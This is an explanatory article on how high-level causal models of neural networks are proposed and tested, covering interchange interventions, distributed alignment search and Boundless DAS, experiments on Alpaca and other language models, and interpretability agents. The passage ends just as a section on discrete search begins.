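# Where high-level causal models of neural networks come from: human hypotheses, discrete search and end-to-end optimisation

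## What it means to align a causal model with a neural network

Causal abstraction is a framework for explaining what a neural network computes. An analyst writes a causal model with a few human-readable variables, then tests whether parts of the network behave as those variables should. If they do, the causal model counts as a simplified but accurate description of the network. The framework is used mostly in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internals.

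"Alignment" here means the mapping that pairs each variable of the small causal model with the part of the network that carries it. This sense is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values.

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers, called activations, and anyone with access to the network can inspect the arithmetic that links one layer to the next. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers therefore already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but lack an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour, which a list of weights and activations does not provide. The paper compares this to studying the weather or an economy, except that researchers can measure and change every small variable in a network exactly.

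### Causal models, graphs and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism, which is the rule that computes its value from the values of others. For example, one causal model of the arithmetic task (a + b) × c has the inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S and an output O. Its mechanisms are S = a + b and O = S × c.

The causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others. Here it has four arrows, from a to S, from b to S, from S to O and from c to O. Geiger and colleagues derive the arrows from the mechanisms. An arrow runs from Y to X, making Y a parent of X, if changing Y alone can change the value that X's mechanism returns for some setting of the other variables. There is no arrow from a to O because changing a does not change O when S is held fixed. Different mechanisms can give the same graph. For example, S = a − b would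 give the same four arrows.

An intervention replaces a mechanism, either with a constant (a hard intervention) or with some other rule (a soft intervention). On the input a = 2, b = 3, c = 4, the model gives S = 5 and O = 20. If the analyst sets S to 3, O becomes 12, although a and b remain 2 and 3. A formula alone does not determine this result. The expressions (a + b) × c and a × c + b × c agree on every input, but a causal model built on the second has the intermediate variables P = a × c and Q = b × c instead of S.

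The small readable model is the high-level model. The low-level model is the network itself, treated as a causal model in which each activation is a variable and its mechanism is the arithmetic that produces it from the previous layer. The low-level graph is usually far denser, but Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) stress in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the high-level graph need not copy that density. A fully connected network can have a high-level model with very few arrows, because a connection may carry nothing that matters to the variable in question.

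Geiger and colleagues formally define an alignment as having two parts. The first is a division of the activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover group for activations that the high-level model ignores. The second is a set of translation functions, which turn the values in each variable's group into a value of that variable. Researchers have to find the translation for intermediate variables such as S, whereas the translation for inputs and outputs is already known, because the network's users know which output stands for "12".

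The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network L, under a given alignment, when two routes always lead to the same place. An analyst can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the high-level model:

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here x is an input, I ← i sets the activations I to the values i, and τ is the translation.

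### One interchange intervention, with numbers

To test this by setting S to 3 inside the network, the analyst would have to know which activation values represent 3. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying the values from a run in which S is 3. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the operation as giving the network's output on one input, the base, with chosen variables set to the values they would take on another input, the source.

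The arithmetic example comes from Stanford's project page *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023). Suppose four neurons in a network encode a + b. The base input is (2 + 3) × 4 and the source input is (1 + 2) × 3.

1. Run the network on the source. It outputs 9. Record the values of the four neurons.
2. Run the network on the base. Left alone, it would output 20.
3. During the base run, overwrite the four neurons with the recorded values and let the later layers finish the computation.

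In the high-level model, S takes its value from the source, 1 + 2 = 3, and c keeps its base value of 4, so the model predicts an output of 12. If the network also outputs 12, the two models agree on this intervention.

An output of 20 would instead suggest that the later layers don't use those neurons for this calculation. If the neurons carried c, the output would be 5 × 3 = 15, and if they carried the final answer, it would be 9. An output of 16 would fit neurons that carry only a, since (1 + 3) × 4 = 16, or only b, since (2 + 2) × 4 = 16. Because one pair of inputs may not distinguish between such possibilities, researchers test many pairs.

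An interchange intervention detects a quantity only if changing it changes the network's output. A common alternative, the probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity off the activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which this happens.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. For a single source input and a set D of possible inputs, with inputs written alike for both models, it is

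$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b \in D}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(N_{Z \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

N_{Z ← s} is the network run on base b, with the value at location Z replaced by its value from the run on source s. H_{S ← s} is the high-level model under the matching swap. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. If one intervention uses k source inputs, the sum runs over all of them and the divisor becomes |D|^{k + 1}. If a, b and c are each a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million base-source pairs, so researchers usually sample the pairs.

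An IIA of 100% over all inputs and all the relevant interventions means that the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment. Lower values indicate how close the model comes to being an exact abstraction, but they need to be compared with a baseline. A useless alignment would score about 50% on a task with two equally common answers, but close to zero on the arithmetic task. Researchers disagree about how much a high IIA proves.

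### How distributed alignment search learns the mapping

Geiger and colleagues (2021) described a method in which researchers formulate a causal model as a hypothesis, search for an alignment with the network, and verify it with interchange interventions. The search tested candidate locations in the network one by one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified two problems with this search. The number of candidates grows very quickly. They estimated that testing every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or about nineteen years. The search also assumes that each variable is stored in its own separate set of neurons, but there is no particular reason for networks to be organised that way.

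Their illustration of this second trouble is small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction: output true when both inputs are 1. The high-level model copies the inputs into two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, and then combines them. The network has two hidden units, and its weights turn the inputs by 20 degrees:

- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- output true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero

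The network gets all four input pairs right. We align V1 with h1, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base values of V1 and h1 with their source values. In the high-level model, V1 becomes true and V2 is already true, so the output should be true. In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60 while h2 keeps its base value of 0.94, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is false. An analyst who stopped there would reject the high-level model.

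The problem is the choice of axes. Each hidden unit mixes both variables, so swapping whole units cannot separate them. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs, which are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum exceeds the threshold by 0.08, so the output is true, as the high-level model requires.

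Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks. Here is how it works, using the arithmetic task as an example.

1. The analyst picks a high-level model, a variable in it (say S), a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, to allot to the variable. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.
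2. The analyst draws a base and a source input and works out, from the high-level model, what the output should be after the swap. For the pair above that label is 12.
3. The network runs on both inputs. A matrix R multiplies the activations of the chosen layer in each run. R is orthogonal, which means that it changes the axes without stretching or squeezing anything.
4. The first k coordinates of the rotated source vector replace those of the rotated base vector. The inverse of R turns the result back to the original axes, and the remaining layers run as usual.
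5. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and gradient descent adjusts R to shrink the gap.

After many such pairs, the first k rotated coordinates pick out the subspace that best plays the part of S. In symbols, if h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + P_1\,R\,h(s)\big)$$

where P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over pairs of inputs, of the cross-entropy between the network's output from h* and the high-level model's output under the matching swap. Cross-entropy is a standard measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answer. Because part of the base survives in P₀, the operation is a soft intervention.

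*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* had already used this training objective to change a network until it realised a given causal model. Geiger and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and trained only the mapping.

In their first experiment, the input is four objects, and the correct answer is true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The team trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy and then tested three high-level models against it. One computes both equalities as intermediate variables, another computes only the left-hand equality, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. For the model with both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the search through groups of neurons reached 0.60. For the model that stores the first object's identity, DAS never exceeded 0.55, which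 is close to guessing. These figures are the best of three runs, on training pairs, so they show what an alignment can achieve more than how a typical run performs. The gap between the candidates is still large, and behaviour alone could not have revealed it because all three models solve the task.

Laird's explanatory article *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) says the rotation mainly assumes that each causal variable occupies a flat, linear subspace of the activations. If a network stores a variable along a curved surface, an orthogonal matrix will capture it only partly. The matrix can also be very large. A layer site of 512 dimensions needs about 260,000 entries, but Geiger and colleagues calculated that rotating all the token positions in a layer of BERT, a modest-sized language model, would take 15.4 billion.

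### How Boundless DAS also learns the size of the subspace

In DAS, the analyst chooses k. If k is too small, the swap leaves part of the variable in the base, and if it is too large, the swap also transfers other information. An exhaustive search for the right k would take 1,024 training runs for an activation vector of 1,024 dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that avoids this search.

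A whole number cannot change by small degrees, and gradient descent needs quantities that can. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the hard cut between "swap" and "keep" with a soft mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. A variable's share of the coordinates runs between two boundaries, and training can move them. For the coordinate with index i, and boundaries at l and u, the weight is

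$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - l}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature that controls how blurred the edges are. The activations after the swap are then a blend:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((1 - M) \circ R\,h(b) + M \circ R\,h(s)\big)$$

The circle stands for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A coordinate with weight 1 comes entirely from the source, and one with weight 0 keeps its base value.

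Training starts at a temperature of 50 and ends at 0.1. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 8. At the starting temperature, coordinate 4 has a weight of about 0.27, and coordinate 20, which is well outside the boundaries, has a weight of about 0.26. Nearly every coordinate is partially swapped, and the loss can move the boundaries in either direction. At the final temperature, the weight of coordinate 4 is practically 1 and that of coordinate 20 is practically 0. For evaluation, the researchers round the mask to ones and zeros, so the reported IIA measures the effect of full swaps, not partial ones.

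Training optimises the rotation and the boundaries together, using the same loss as before. This reduced the compute required enough for Wu and colleagues to try the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in a price-tagging task. They still chose which layers and token positions to examine, and they ran the training at each of them.

### What the method needs before it can start

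Step 2 of the procedure requires the high-level model because the network's ordinary behaviour does not supply the label 12 for this pair of inputs. Without a swap, the network outputs 20 on the base and 9 on the source, and its output after a swap depends on the rotation that training is meant to find. The label 12 comes from the high-level model, in which a variable S equals a + b and the output is S times c.

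A different high-level model would give a different label. If the model first computes P = a × c and Q = b × c, swapping P from the same source into the same base gives 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15. DAS would then look for a subspace whose replacement makes the network output 15. The analyst can compare how well the two searches succeeded, but only if both models have already been proposed.

The method's prerequisites, according to Geiger and colleagues, include "a partial or complete causal graph" with defined variables and the ability to generate counterfactual examples from it. In a partial graph, an analyst may name a single intermediate variable and leave the rest of the computation inside the output's mechanism, as in the candidate that tracked only the left-hand equality. The analyst must still define that variable and specify how the output depends on it.

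It helps to keep apart the things that somebody studying an unfamiliar network does not know.

| Unknown | In the arithmetic example | Who or what settles it in DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | There is an intermediate quantity S | The analyst, in advance |
| Arrows | a and b feed S; S and c feed O | The analyst, in advance |
| Mechanisms | S = a + b; O = S × c | The analyst, in advance |
| Alignment | The subspace that carries S | Gradient descent, at a site the analyst picks; Boundless DAS also learns the subspace's size |

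The method solves only for the last row, so a mistake in the rows above carries through to it. If the network never computes a + b, there is no right subspace to find, and even the best rotation will be wrong. Researchers cannot tell from a low score which row is wrong. Wu and colleagues note that a failed search does not prove that structure is missing, because the network may store the variable in a strongly non-linear way, and because researchers can test only the causal models they think of.

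The table also shows why the problem is harder than ordinary causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data. In causal discovery, researchers commonly start with a list of measured variables and look for the arrows between them. In a neural network, the measured variables are the activations and the arrows between them are already known, but the readable variables are missing.

When Boundless DAS was released, its Stanford project page acknowledged that the work relies on high-level causal models known in advance. The page's list of limitations, dated 9 May 2023, calls this "unrealistic in many real-world applications", where such models "are hidden as well". For future work, it suggests finding the high-level graph by a discrete search guided by heuristics, "or even end-to-end optimized with", where the sentence breaks off. The page therefore names two directions, a step-by-step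 search through whole candidate graphs and continuous optimisation by gradient descent, but does not specify a method for either.

A year later, *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) still described learning an abstraction from data, with the high-level model unknown, as an open problem. Several groups have since worked on it, but in most current applications an expert still proposes the high-level model and then tests it, according to Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They note that people can write down a procedure for adding two-digit numbers because people have mastered addition. They do not think it is possible to list and test candidates for a network trained to solve protein folding, which nobody fully understands.

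## The view that people or language models can propose the high-level model

People who can do a task can usually describe several ways of doing it. On this view, starting without a high-level model is not much of an obstacle, because researchers can list candidates and use interchange interventions to reject those that do not fit the network. Once a model has passed such tests, others can reuse it, as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) did with models from earlier work.

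One advantage of this approach is that the first guess does not have to be right, because the list only needs to contain one good candidate. Another is that interventions can distinguish between candidates that behave identically on ordinary inputs. We also learn something about the network when a candidate succeeds, although Wu and colleagues note that even a candidate with an IIA of 100% may not be the only correct description.

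### The price-tagging experiment

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the LLaMA language model. Earlier studies had examined small networks trained for one task, whereas Alpaca could do the task in this study without further training. The team asked it to say yes if an item's price fell between two stated amounts and no otherwise, then gave the price. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the right answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. The team drew the amounts at random between $0.00 and $9.99, but kept the width of the range between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. Within them, it answered 85% of prompts correctly.

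They wrote down four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- **Left Boundary** has one true-or-false variable, whether the price is above the lower bound. The output mechanism does the rest.
- **Left and Right Boundary** has two such variables, one for each bound, and answers yes if both are true.
- **Mid-point Distance** computes the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width. The team aligned only the mid-point.
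- **Bracket Identity** stores the range as a single variable and answers yes if the price lies inside it.

Two made-up prompts show how a swap distinguishes the models. The base has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 1.00, so the right answer is no. The source has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 5.00, so the right answer is yes. In both boundary models, the source's check on the lower bound is true. Copying it into the base changes the answer to yes, because 1.00 is below the base's upper bound of 6.00. In Mid-point Distance, the swap replaces the base's mid-point with 5.50. The price is 4.50 away from it, which is more than half the base's width (2.00), so the answer stays no. In Bracket Identity, 1.00 lies outside the source's range, so the answer also stays no.

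The team ran Boundless DAS separately at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also ran it at the token just before the price, where they expected to find nothing. Each rotation matrix was 4,096 by 4,096, with 16.8 million entries. They trained each matrix from three random starting points and kept the best result.

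| Candidate | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both boundary models score above Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85, which is possible because a swap sometimes makes the network answer correctly when it otherwise would not. Their scores are high around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, fall over the next four tokens and rise again at the final token, just before the answer. The other two candidates have middling scores everywhere. Where an alignment succeeds, the variable occupies only 5–10% of the activation space.

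Left Boundary is the two-variable model with the second check moved into the output mechanism, so the two successful candidates don't really conflict. Left Boundary is less specific but scored higher, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the greater difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

The choice of tokens also matters for the two high-level models that failed, which use a mid-point and a range. The network can't compute a boundary check until the price appears, but a mid-point or a range depends only on the earlier instruction, so the network could hold it at tokens that the team did not search. The low scores are good evidence that the later tokens do not carry these quantities, but weaker evidence that they are absent from the network as a whole.

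#### Transfer tests and controls

An alignment with 16.8 million trainable parameters might fit the training prompts by chance, so the team froze the learned alignments and tested them in new conditions. One test changed the price range, with the alignment for Left Boundary trained on 5.49 to 8.49 and tested on 2.51 to 5.51. The other tests used the two-variable model and either added irrelevant opening text written by GPT-4 or changed the required answers from yes and no to True and False.

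| Condition | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Range used in training | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant opening text | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| True and False as answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The alignments' scores fell very little. With the new answer words, they fell mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the network is already preparing to output a particular word. More surprisingly, on prompts that Alpaca got wrong (last row), the swaps still had the predicted effect 71% of the time, and the pattern across layers and tokens resembled the original. Alpaca may run the same procedure on these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

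In one control, the team replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The IIA of the two-variable model fell from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10, at the token where the boundary checks appear.

Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIA reached 0.69 at some tokens, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (0.66). The method could even find subspaces that pushed the output towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". A large network evidently contains enough accidental structure for gradient descent to exploit, and they expected very large networks to be more prone to this. The IIA of these accidental alignments fell to zero on every transfer test and on a second random network.

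This control makes the transfer tests more convincing than the main scores. The rejected candidates scored 0.70 and 0.72, hardly more than training can achieve with random weights. An alignment that still holds for a new price range and new answer words is much harder to dismiss as a product of that training.

### The same approach on larger models

Researchers have since tested hand-written causal models on networks much larger than Alpaca. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the last of which is nearly sixty times the size of Alpaca. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and may not see what the other does. The network has to answer a question about what one character believes a container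 holds.

In their causal model, every character, container and drink receives a number for its order of appearance. A question about a character and a container first retrieves the number of the matching drink, then uses that number to look up the drink's name. The model therefore makes an unusual prediction about swapping activations from a source story into a base story. Suppose the base story mentions coffee and beer, and the correct answer is coffee. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has different drinks, and its answer is tea. If the activations at the last token carry the drink's name, the swap should produce "tea". If they carry only its number, the network should look up the other drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

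The network did both, at different depths. Swaps at the last token between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The team tested 80 stories at each layer, all of which the network answered correctly without a swap. A mistaken hypothesis would be unlikely to predict an answer that is correct for neither story, so this result is stronger support than a high score on a yes-or-no task.

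Prakash and colleagues based their causal model partly on experiments on the network. Before writing the model, they swapped whole activation vectors to trace which words influenced the final token and at which layers. A person proposing a model can therefore use such experiments, and does not need to know in advance how the network solves the task. However, the stories were short templates, built so that the researchers could compute every counterfactual answer.

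*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used interchange interventions and learned subspaces to test hypotheses about how Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. It concluded that the network uses base-10 addition. An analyst reasoning only from the task might well have proposed addition modulo 7 for days of the week.

### What a low score leaves open

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that the workflow can show "that a hypothesis is imperfect, but not how to improve it". If Wu and colleagues had thought only of Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity, they would have had two scores of about 0.7, which would not have led them to a pair of boundary checks.

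Middling scores are particularly hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider an alignment for which 70% of swaps succeed. The high-level model could be a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one.

IIA also uses only the high-level model's output after an intervention. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it ignores the model's variables, mechanisms and graph. For example, adding a variable that does not affect the output under any of the tested swaps would leave the score unchanged.

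The most serious limit, which Wu and colleagues conceded, is that researchers can test only the models they think of. Pîslar and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many candidate models, because one can always add useless steps to an algorithm. Researchers therefore list the procedures that seem natural to them. This works for comparing prices, where there are only a few sensible methods and a network may well have learned one of them. It gives no assurance when the network uses a method that people would not think of.

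### Using different models for different inputs

A proposed causal model with a middling score may be right about some inputs and wrong about others. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which their causal model held without exception. Pîslar and colleagues consider that test too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. They relax it and let different causal models cover different inputs.

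They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. A network could add these numbers in several orders, so any given layer might hold the three numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the total. For each possibility, they wrote a causal model with a single intermediate variable, and they ran DAS at every layer.

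The team could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative candidate model was fully accurate. The candidate that adds X and Y first did better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not yet processed Z when it processes Y. But the network did not switch cleanly from one stage to the next at any layer. The team concluded that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

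A combined model splits the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each. In the paper's illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and otherwise adds all three at once. If X, Y and Z are 2, 5 and 4, the variable for X + Y is 7, the variables of the other two models are empty, and the output is 7 + 4 = 11.

One of the available models is always trivial. It computes the total in one step and passes it to the output, so it had a perfect score at every layer while revealing nothing about the calculation. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two quantities. Faithfulness is the IIA. Strength is the share of inputs that the combined model explains with something other than the trivial model:

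$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

If 250 of the 1,000 possible sums are assigned to the trivial model, the strength is 0.75. An analyst can always raise faithfulness by reducing strength, so the useful comparison is between models' strengths at the same level of faithfulness.

To divide the inputs, the team first measured how each candidate performs on every pair of inputs. A pair allows two swaps, one in each direction, and scores 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many succeed. The algorithm then works greedily, which means that it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

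1. For each candidate, rank the inputs by how well they swap with the others.
2. Add inputs to the candidate's group in that order for as long as the group's average score meets a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, and remove those inputs from the pool.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until none are left or no candidate can meet the threshold.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models explained more inputs than any of their components when the threshold was 0.9 or higher. The gain was clearer on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates 64 short logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The candidate models came from two methods, working outwards from the brackets or first rewriting the expression with De Morgan's laws, which turn the example into "X or not Y". At layer 10, when every swap had to succeed, single models explained at most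 about half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. With a threshold of 0.8, single and combined models did equally well.

The algorithm chooses inputs because their swaps succeed, so high faithfulness within a group is guaranteed, and only the size of the group is a finding. It returns each group as a list of inputs without identifying what they have in common, although Li and colleagues have since refined hypotheses using the inputs on which they fail. Most importantly, each component is still a model that somebody wrote, so combining them makes better use of the existing candidates but adds no new ideas.

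### Language models as proposers

If people think of too few candidate high-level models, a language model could suggest more. The Stanford page for Boundless DAS already listed this among its goals in 2023. It describes future work in which a loop involving GPT-4 or a human expert would replace the fixed high-level model.

The fullest demonstration that a language model can usefully propose causal graphs comes from outside interpretability. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) builds world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It learns a model of a simulated business from a written description and recorded data. It needs a causal graph for quantities that vary by chance, such as the number of customers.

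The system first asks a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to put the variables in an order in which causes precede effects, and then to name the causes of each variable. Several repetitions give several starting graphs. A search then changes arrows at random and looks for a graph E with a high value of

$$J(E) = \frac{1}{|D|}\log p(D \mid E) \;-\; \lambda_1 \frac{|E|}{|V|^2} \;+\; \lambda_2 \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(E)$$

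The first term measures how well the graph fits the data D. The second penalises graphs with many arrows, where |E| is the number of arrows and |V| the number of variables. The third uses the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the proposed relationships are consistent with the description. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. The search uses simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse graph to avoid getting stuck.

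In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that customer satisfaction raises the number of customers on the same day, which the description had not mentioned. It also added a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk. An agent that planned with the learned graph finished 50 days with an average budget of 9,951, compared with 4,853 when it treated the variables as independent and 1,670 when it used a graph that started from random arrows without the language model's help. In a more complex theme-park simulator, the agent avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs, compared with 29% when it treated the variables as independent.

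The coffee-shop models were about equally accurate at prediction, with no statistically significant differences. The choice of graph mattered only when an agent acted on the predictions. Similarly, the candidate models for Alpaca agreed on every ordinary prompt and differed only under intervention.

The comparison with random arrows removes both the language model's starting graphs and its influence on the search, so it does not show which of them helped. A larger difficulty is that CASSANDRA starts with a list of named variables, such as satisfaction and cleanliness, each described in plain English. GPT-4.1-mini can guess that satisfaction affects customer numbers because its training data includes text about shops. A network's activations have no such names, and the intermediate variables are part of what researchers want to find. CASSANDRA is therefore good evidence that a language model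 can suggest arrows between known variables, but very indirect evidence that it could propose a high-level model of another network. Lymperopoulos and colleagues add that performance depends on the language model's knowledge and on the quality of the description.

#### Agents that study networks

Some recent systems work on network internals. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which proposes an explanation for a feature, meaning a pattern of activation that seems to stand for something, then tests and revises the explanation. InterpAgent intervenes on one feature at a time. A causal model requires tracing how features work together in a computation, which the paper leaves to future work.

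Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, come closer to having a language model propose the high-level model. They study circuits, which are sets of network components that carry out a particular task. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the list of components and has to work out what each one does. In each round it examines the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, which can include swapping activations between prompts. The agent used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar functions.

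The team used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched published explanations of six circuits. The agent did fairly well but did not consistently reach the level of the human analyses. It also did no better than a simpler system in which Claude receives a fixed set of experimental results and writes its explanations in one pass, so the ability to design experiments brought no measurable gain on these tasks.

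Some of the agreement may have come from Claude's memory. One of the six tasks is a well-known test in which a network completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked, Claude could list the parts of the published circuit and their functions without seeing any experimental results. To test how much this mattered, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the results. Performance dropped sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. At lower noise levels performance barely changed, which could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still interpret the noisy results.

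The published explanations were not fully reliable either. One described a component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new examples the component attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues count this as a flaw in the evaluation, and it is one if the aim is to measure how well an agent investigates. But informed guesses are useful to somebody who needs candidate high-level models, because interchange interventions can test a guess from any source. The evaluation covered a handful of much-studied behaviours that people had already explained, so the result does not show that a language model could propose a good candidate for a behaviour that people have not explained. Claude Opus 4.1 also dates from 2025, and newer models might do better,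 though their training data will also contain more of the published answers.

None of these agents produces a complete high-level model. Descriptions such as "this component copies the name" identify possible variables, but an interchange intervention also requires a rule for computing the output after a swap. Someone would have to turn the descriptions into such rules before using DAS.

### Training the network to follow a chosen model

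A different response is to stop guessing which model the network follows and train it to follow one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* calls this interchange intervention training. The analyst chooses a causal model H and decides in advance which activations Z should carry a variable S. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(H_{S \leftarrow s}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{Z \leftarrow s}(b)\Big)$$

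where b is the base and s is the source. This is the objective that DAS later borrowed, except that here the location is fixed and the weights change. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network with respect to that variable.

The paper's worked example is again logical conjunction, with a different small network:

- h1 = 0.45 × x1 + 0.05 × x2
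- h2 = 0.05 × x1 + 0.5 × x2
- output true if h1 + h2 − 1 is above zero

The network gets all four inputs right. The causal model again copies the inputs into V1 and V2, and the analyst wants h1 to represent V1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h1 should make the output true, because both variables in the causal model are now 1. In the network, h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, so the total is 0.05 below the threshold and it outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

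A single training update changes the weights slightly. On the same swap, h1 is now 0.5012 and h2 is 0.5512, and the output is about 0.13 above the threshold. All 32 swaps succeed, and the network still answers all four inputs correctly.

The same study applied the method to three larger networks: one for images, one that turns instructions into movements on a grid, and one that classifies the logical relation between sentences. In the image task, the input is four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The causal model specifies how this pointer works but not how to recognise handwriting. An analyst can therefore impose the part of a solution that people understand and let the network learn the rest from data. On all three tasks, the method achieved higher IIA and higher accuracy on unfamiliar combinations than two other ways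 of using the same causal model: training the network to predict the causal model's variables as an extra task, and generating additional training examples from the causal model.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also uses this method to build causal structure into a network, which predicts blood glucose for patients with type 1 diabetes. It warns that results can depend on which parts of the network the analyst assigns to which variables, so the analyst has to choose both the high-level model and this assignment well.

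Interchange intervention training is useful to someone who has a trustworthy causal model and wants a network that respects it. It does not help find the model. The researcher supplies the model, which is then "tested or imposed", as Tomaszewski (2026) puts it in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* The method also cannot reveal how an existing network works, because it changes the network. If training makes a network compute a + b before multiplying by c, a perfect IIA afterwards is no evidence that the network computed a + b first before it was trained this way.

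## The view that the model should be found by discrete search

An algorithm could work through candidate high-level models systematically, instead of testing only those a person thinks of. A discrete search starts from one complete model, makes a small change such as adding an arrow, scores the result and keeps the change if the score improves. The Stanford page for Boundless DAS suggested in 2023 that such a search might find the high-level graph.

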